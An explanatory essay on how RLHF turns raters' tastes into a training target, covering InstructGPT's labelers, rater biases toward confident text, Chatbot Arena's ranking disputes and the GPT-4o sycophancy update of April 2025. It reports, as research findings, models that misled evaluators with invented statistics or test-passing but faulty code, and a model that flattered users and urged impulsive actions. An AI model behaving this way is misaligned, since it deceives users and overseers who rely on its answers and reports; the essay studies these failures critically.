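# Raters' tastes and expert standards in judging AI output

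## How raters' preferences become a model's training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to produce answers that people prefer. People pick the better of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. The method became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and developers still use it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions up to September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer course of training that also includes practice on problems with checkable answers. Within that course, RLHF largely teaches style, along with preferences that are hard to quantify.

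The people who make the comparisons are called raters. Some are paid, and others are users asked to choose between two replies while using a product. Companies often use the same kind of people to judge whether the training worked. A high score may then show that the model has learned its raters' tastes without showing that its output is good. This matters a good deal for fiction, poetry and prose style, though it would hardly matter for arithmetic, where problems have correct answers.

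### One prompt, from base model to rater

In February 2025 Lambert asked two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for the same thing, a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. This request is a convenient example to follow through the whole process.

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues a request as it would any other text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Given the goldfish request, a base model might write a poem or add a second request about a hamster.

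Developers next show the model many requests, each with a good answer, and train it to predict the answers. After this instruction training, the model writes a poem when somebody asks for one, but developers have not yet taught it which of two poems is better.

The model writes two poems, and a rater chooses between them. In training, both candidates usually come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Lambert's pair came from rival companies, but the rater's task is the same. One of his poems rhymes in couplets throughout and closes on "love and grace". The other rhymes more loosely and includes a joke about a three-second memory, some fresh flakes and the prospect of a castle. A rater who wants a poem to sound like a poem might choose the first, while one who has read many such couplets might prefer the second. Lambert prints them side by side because the choice has no single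 correct answer, unlike a question about who is president.

Developers ask raters to choose between answers instead of marking each one out of ten because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method at OpenAI. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work. Developers still kept only which answer won and discarded the strength of the preference. The winner only had to be better than the answer it was compared with.

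Raters often disagree even when they only have to choose between outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, where guessing would produce 25 percent agreement. On two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. One of these tasks was to pick the most cheerful continuation of a story, and on it the researchers agreed with their hired raters only 38 percent of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers.

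### The reward model

No company can put every poem its model writes in front of a rater. It trains a reward model instead, usually by taking a copy of the language model and changing its last layer so that it outputs one number, r, for a given prompt and answer. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

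Here P is the probability that a rater picks poem A over poem B, r_A and r_B are the two poems' scores, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 for poem A gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

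The gap between two poems' scores therefore measures how lopsided a vote between them would be, not how much better one is. A small merit that nearly everyone notices can earn more reward than a large one that many people overlook. Suppose 95 raters in 100 prefer one of two nearly identical poems because the other has a misprint. The gap that fits this vote is the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9. If 60 in 100 prefer a superb poem to a competent one, and the other 40 miss its merits, the gap is about 0.4.

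The single number also reflects everything else that influenced the rater. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

### Optimization and its brake

The developers now let the language model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw, and Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained optimization to end in incoherent prose. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. What they maximize is

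average of r(x, y) − β · KL(P_new, P_old)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, P_old the model's output probabilities before this stage and P_new its probabilities now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P_new/P_old) over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of each unit of distance.

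This problem has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. An answer the old model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is very high, so training at this stage mostly selects among answers the model could already write.

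The smaller β is, the more strongly the ideal model favors the text raters prefer. Suppose the old model was equally likely to produce either of two goldfish poems, and 70 raters in 100 prefer the one in couplets, giving it a reward 0.85 higher. With β at 1, the ideal model writes the couplets 70 times for every 30 of the other poem, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the ratio becomes exp(8.5), roughly 4,800 to 1, so the other poem almost disappears even though 30 raters in 100 preferred it. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries, but they also rescaled their rewards, so the comparison is good only for the order of magnitude. Actual training stops short of this ideal. In one of their experiments, a sizeable gap remained after two million sample texts, and longer training closed most of it.

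Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. If the best model for a given reward has the form above, then the reward equals β · log(P_new/P_old) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for two poems written to the same prompt cancels the extra term. The formula then expresses the raters' choices in terms of the language model's probabilities. Developers can fit it directly, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the old model and lowering that of each rejected one. Ideally, DPO arrives at the same model as training with a separate reward model would, and the result still depends on who the raters were and why they chose as they did.

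### An early trial on stories and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues tried the method on fiction. They gave GPT-2, a small model by present standards, short excerpts from a collection of books and had it continue each by about a sentence. For one version of the model, raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation; for another, the most vividly descriptive. Five thousand comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the new model's text to the original's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. In one example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with three ordinary lines of dialogue. In all three of the cheerful model's continuations, the constable smiles, once with twinkling eyes. The training succeeded, since raters had been choosing happy text, but the example also shows how quickly a model can start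 repeating what raters prefer.

The same researchers got a more troubling result when they trained a model to write summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles, but the model was mostly copying. It took 71 percent of its sentences for Reddit and 98 percent for news whole from the source. Raters liked the first three sentences of each text even better than the model's summaries. Copying does help accuracy, since a copied sentence usually stays true, and the researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. But they had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and they concluded that the raters had been judging something else, perhaps because checking for copied text is quick. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because a good result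 shows only that the model has fitted those people's judgements.

### Four things a score may measure

The Reddit raters recorded what they liked at first reading, and preference data generally record no more than this kind of quick choice between two texts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that such a choice may not express a settled preference. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave what amounted to random replies. In two sets of ratings of AI output, they found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Their data concern harm and values, and they accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers are probably stable. One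 could test whether choices between two competent poems are also stable by showing the same raters the same pair a month later.

A single comparison doesn't measure how much a user will like a style over time. A user may enjoy the couplets about love and grace at first but find them grating by the tenth poem that ends the same way, and the rater sees only one of those ten poems.

Experts judge differently from raters. A poet or an editor might object that the images of a bowl, a bright fish and an ocean in its heart are the first anyone would think of. A rater with only two minutes has little reason to raise that objection. Experts may also be wrong or disagree with each other.

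Other properties, such as whether a proof is valid or a date is right, can be checked without asking what anyone likes. Lambert asked another model for the goldfish poem with the added rule that every sentence begin with the letter g, and a few lines of code can check whether the poem follows this rule. His remark that the version without the rule was the worse poem reflects his own taste. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same distinction in a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people, and asked what an objective reward for telling a joke would be.

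### The concern, and a reply

The worry about raters' tastes can be set out as an argument.

1. RLHF trains a model to maximize a prediction of what raters prefer.
2. Developers often evaluate the result by asking similar raters, or language models that imitate them.
3. In some domains, what raters prefer and what is good come apart.
4. In those domains, therefore, scores can rise while quality does not.

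The first premise is true almost by construction, but the prediction can be poor. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models reach 95 percent accuracy on a benchmark built around safety, facts and instructions. On pairs of creative and persuasive texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, the most common type of reward model fell to 52.7 percent, where chance is 50 percent. If that result is typical, a model in training may learn rough correlates of its raters' taste in prose, such as length, more than the taste itself, which makes the worry worse.

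The second premise is about what developers do, so their own reports can settle it. The third needs evidence from each domain, and the summaries provide one example. Finding others requires an independent standard, meaning judges and criteria that played no part in the training and weren't chosen because they agree with those that did. If these judges agree with the raters in a domain, the argument fails for that domain.

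Another reply is that pleasing readers is part of what writing is for. Lambert maintains that the manner of an answer affects how well people take it in. His example is someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A curt answer and a kind one can both recommend practice and rest, but the kind one would probably help a frightened person more. If raters prefer it, they seem to be right about its quality. Similarly, it would be strange to judge comic verse without considering whether anyone enjoys it.

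I think this reply is correct, and it rules out treating raters' preferences as mere error. But it is compatible with premise 3, because raters are unusual readers. They read a text because a task requires it, compare it with one or a few others under someone else's instructions, and are seldom affected by the result.

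## InstructGPT: raters from the same pool trained the model and graded it

Ziegler and colleagues had called it perilous to evaluate a model with the people who trained it. Three years later OpenAI did so again on a larger scale with InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose the raters, whom they call labelers, and what the work involved. They also tested whether the model had merely learned these raters' habits.

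### Choosing and instructing the labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. To screen candidates, it had them flag texts likely to provoke strong negative feelings, rank several model answers to the same request, and write their own answers to some delicate requests. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75 percent of the time. They graded the written answers out of 7 and wanted an average of about 6. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize offensive speech. These cutoffs were not strict, and the researchers made the final choice by their own judgement.

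This kind of test screens out careless workers. It also penalizes careful candidates who disagree with the researchers about what makes a good answer, because it scores candidates against the researchers' ranking.

The researchers told labelers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer used clear language, addressed the question the user meant to ask and didn't ramble. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This is a sensible way to judge a reply to an email, but it suits fiction less well, and one of the example requests in the instructions was for a story about a wise frog. Labelers who were unsure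 could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Nearly 90 percent had a university degree. The published results give their level of education but not what they studied, so they don't show how many had studied writing.

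### One workforce at every stage

The labelers began by writing the example answers for instruction training, along with 11,295 of the 12,725 requests in this part of the training data. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 further requests, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Each ranking gave the reward model between six and 36 comparisons to learn from. OpenAI tested the finished models on requests from customers whose requests it had kept out of the training data, but the same team of labelers graded the answers in the main evaluation.

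Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put a short text with examples of what to do before each request, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

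The labelers' taste also influenced GPT-3's side of the comparison. Two of the researchers competed to find the best introductory text for GPT-3, and the winning text was the one that earned it the highest score from the reward model, which predicted the labelers' preferences. This made the comparison fairer to GPT-3, because the labelers were likely to prefer it in that form. It also meant that the labelers' predicted preferences had helped select both sides of the comparison.

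Much of the improvement was surely real. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began to tell one, which a rater could prefer without having refined taste. On tasks where an answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When the request asked for respectful language, an automatic detector found about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs from InstructGPT than from GPT-3. But the largest category of customer requests, at 45.6 percent, was for new text, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. For a request like that, the evaluation's only measure of literary quality was what the labelers liked.

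### New labelers from the same vendors

The model might have learned the quirks of the about 40 labelers who trained it. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, the held-out labelers, who produced no training data. They came from the same vendors but didn't take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers.

The held-out labelers also agreed with each other slightly more often than the training labelers did, 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time against 72.6 ± 1.5 percent. That is surprising because only the training labelers had passed a test of agreement, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

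The researchers also tested how well a reward model could predict the choices of labelers it had not learned from. They divided the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of the left-out group's choices, only slightly below the 72.4 ± 0.4 percent for labelers whose choices had been used in training. All five groups belonged to the screened team, however, so this experiment is weaker evidence about outsiders than the held-out vote.

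These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply learned the peculiarities of the individual labelers who trained it. The held-out labelers, who had not been selected for agreeing with the researchers, liked the model just as much, so that selection probably doesn't account for the high win rate.

But a fresh sample from the same pool cannot reveal a taste that the whole pool shares. Suppose 70 percent of the people who take such jobs prefer the goldfish poem in rhyming couplets. Labelers from the pool train a model to write couplets, and about 70 percent of a new group from the pool then prefer the result. The second vote shows that the first group was typical of the pool, but not whether readers outside it would like the couplets or whether a poet would think them good.

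Ouyang and colleagues describe one habit that may have spread in this way. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this because of the many unknown factors, and mentioned the cannonball's weight and density. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. New labelers with the same instruction would probably reward the same hedging, which would raise the model's score in a vote among them.

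Independent raters would come from elsewhere and apply their own criteria. OpenAI's second, held-out group was only partly independent. Its members had produced no training data, and OpenAI had not screened them for agreement with its researchers, but they came through the same vendors as the first group, used the same interface and got their task from the same researchers.

### Whose preferences these were

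Ouyang and colleagues claimed less than their win rates might suggest. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labelers, who were doing a paid job under particular instructions. The researchers' own preferences influenced the model through those instructions and through the answers they gave labelers in the chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced it by supplying many of the requests. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone at once.

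The InstructGPT paper also acknowledges that, to save money, usually only one labeler judged each comparison. The training data therefore generally don't show where labelers would have disagreed.

OpenAI published its screening criteria, parts of its instructions and the survey, so outsiders can examine them. It is harder to establish what developers disclose about their raters today. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they reveal, including the wages paid for data labor, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, a marked fall from the year before. That average also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, so it is only weak evidence about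 raters. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists 13 companies, some of them new to the index, and stricter versions of several indicators. Either change could have lowered the average.

### What quick judgements miss

A year after InstructGPT, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what goes into a rater's overall score. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, checked the texts for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals to answer. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

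The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while false statements and misreporting material supplied in the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that the study could hardly have detected one.

Lack of time is a likely reason. The overall raters earned £0.30 per pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than a minute and a half. Raters can easily spot a refusal in that time but may miss an incorrect step in a recipe.

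Even people whose job was to find errors had trouble separating one fault from another. The researchers mixed in some texts that a model had written for a different request. The checkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements and self-contradictions in them. Pairing a text with the wrong request doesn't make it false or self-contradictory, and the researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the later judgements.

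In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Without an instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3 percent of texts and the researchers found them in 20.3 percent. For authoritative texts, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2 percent and the researchers' rose to 24.6 percent. For cautious texts, the figures were 7.1 and 12.5 percent. The crowdworkers thus judged the cautious texts the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

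The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and admit that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples covered five instructions, about 60 texts for each, so a few more or fewer errors would noticeably change the percentages. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

In the first experiment, the crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, which the researchers considered good. But people who seldom report errors will agree on most texts, including those in which they have all missed one. The 77.3 percent agreement among OpenAI's held-out labelers likewise measures how consistently they judged, not whether they were judging the right thing.

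Hosking and colleagues also found that texts that sounded more assertive got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores. They had some preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters thought equally good, though the models differed in other ways too.

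If OpenAI's researchers were right about the pumpkin example, their labelers had encouraged hedging, while the Prolific raters seem to have favored confidence. The two groups had different instructions, and instructions can affect ratings. In the Prolific study, raters' overall scores tracked a text's errors more closely when they had just checked it for errors. Developers may be able to correct some of these biases by changing what they ask raters to do.

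### Did training make the mistakes worse?

If raters trust confident falsehoods, training on their choices might teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to test this by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

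For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They meant this reward to imitate the people in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own to check programs.

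The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork for the reading task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they earned more when they were right. They didn't know whether a text came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
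|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. One trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator to accept it. Trained models also wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests an evaluator thought to run. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent, though evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

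Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less. The researchers took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their training code worked.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later reviewed that code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward undesirable shortcuts. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They repeated only that experiment, so the other results could still hold up, but none of the increases in the table is now reliable evidence of an effect of ordinary RLHF.

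Some other evidence suggests that satisfaction and honesty can diverge. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more frequent.

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training code matters less for the error rates they measured before RLHF. On the reading task, evaluators were wrong about 41 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two answers. Some of these errors were "not sure" responses, which the researchers counted as rejecting the model's answer. But the evaluators were experienced readers with a financial incentive to be right, and the answer key came from groups of three to five people who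 had read the same passages without a time limit.

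## Users' votes: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The raters described so far worked under a researcher's instructions, usually for pay. Developers can also learn what people like from votes that users cast while working with a model for their own purposes. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects such votes to rank models from rival companies. OpenAI collects them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In April 2025, each kind of vote led to a dispute over what users' approval is worth.

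### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any request, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled A and B. Visitors can send further messages before they vote. They can pick either answer as the better one, call the contest a tie, or mark both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence the choice.

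The site scores models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers also use this formula to train reward models, but Arena applies it to whole models instead of individual answers. Arena finds the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong model counts for more. A simple count of wins would favor a model that happened to face weak opponents. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other matches connects them.

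The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the decisive votes between them. Models close together in rank can be nearly level. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the ranking for 12–18 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 1525 points and the tenth model had 1494, a 31-point gap that corresponds to the leader winning about 54 percent of decisive votes.

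As with reward models, only the differences between scores matter, so a high rank doesn't mean visitors found a model's answers good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters, tracked by network address, became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

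The researchers think better models had raised people's expectations. If so, choosing the better of two answers is a steadier measure than deciding whether either is good enough, which supports Arena's method. It would also mean that visitors' standards come partly from the models they have used.

### Llama 4 and its two versions

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. Willison reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction, saying he had missed that Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". That version was different from the model people could download. According to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, Meta had "optimized" the experimental version "for conversationality".

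LMArena, as the site was then called, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, reproduced by Willison, LMArena promised to change its policies and published more than 2,000 of the version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that these showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

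This could happen without anyone falsifying a vote, because visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, and Meta had apparently made it with such visitors in mind. The fall of 30 places doesn't measure the effect of manner alone, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. The Decoder also cautions that the scores of neighboring models often differed only marginally.

### Correcting for length and formatting

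LMArena already had a way to estimate how much an answer's appearance contributes to its success. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had introduced this correction, called style control, in August 2024. They added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

P(left answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_L − s_R + c · z)))

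Here s_L and s_R are the two models' scores, z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their total length, and c is the weight voters give to length. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The full version also counts headings, bold type and lists.

Suppose two equally good models answer a prompt, one in 600 tokens and the other in 200, so z is 0.5. If c is 0.8, the longer answer wins about 60 percent of the time. The ordinary ranking counts that advantage as part of the model's strength, while style control attributes it to length. The regression can separate the effect of length from the model's strength because each model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some contests and shorter in others.

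Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The Decoder found that the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth with style control on.

The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer to a hard problem may be longer because it explains the reasoning, and the explanation may make it better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out such cases, and they hoped to run randomized trials. Showing voters the same content at two lengths would measure the effect of length more directly.

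Other tastes still affect the score because the formula has no term for them. The first version of style control did not adjust for emojis or emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added both. Neither version adjusts for flattery, confident error, or poems that repeatedly end on "love and grace". A model that gains votes through any of these would keep its advantage after the correction.

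### Private tests and published scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that companies could also gain from the way Arena handled unreleased models. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had complained to the site about how seldom visitors saw one of them. Using data on about two million contests, the researchers found that companies could test many versions under false names and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main site between January and March 2025.

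A score depends partly on which visitors happen to vote, so the highest of several scores will, on average, exceed the score of a single entry, even if every entry is the same model. To check this on the site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

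Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits this noise. Arena's reply is more persuasive about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the gain from testing 20 versions was about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

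The two sides were partly measuring different things. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so for a gain of 50 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, chance accounts for a standard deviation of only about 11, so most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much visitors like each version.

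Arena welcomes that part of the gain, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But if Meta released whichever of 27 versions visitors liked most, those visitors would have helped to choose the product as well as grade it. More votes would remove the luck from the released version's score, but not the fit to visitors' taste. Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not establish how Meta chose among them.

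Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that the policy was open to any developer, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. It nevertheless promised that when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model received 2,000 new votes.

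Companies also get training data from the Arena. LMArena's policy is to share conversations from tests of unreleased models with their makers to help improve them. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent.

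To test the effect of such data, the researchers trained models on the same total amount of text but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests. The extra Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is judged by a language model, not by human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, but that correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the tests. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to do better on Arena-style requests, but not how many human votes this would win.

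### Arena in 2026

Arena kept growing despite the criticism. By 21 August 2026, its text ranking included 394 models and drew on more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a survey of the rankings by the Iranian agency Mehr News. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena has a commercial reason to keep the companies it ranks content, to the extent that they are also its customers.

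In 2026 Arena also began measuring factual accuracy by extracting and verifying the checkable claims in answers. This addresses some complaints that voters reward impressive errors. It helps little with short stories, where readers may want statements that are false.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These accounts are the main evidence about what happened inside the company, and OpenAI had an interest in how the events were presented.

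OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

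OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the new reward had probably increased sycophancy further, because users' clicks sometimes favor agreeable answers. The shorter account is compatible with this: it says that OpenAI focused on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

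Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of requests covering subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Clicks had also been a reward in training, so a model that had learned to get them would naturally do well on that measure.

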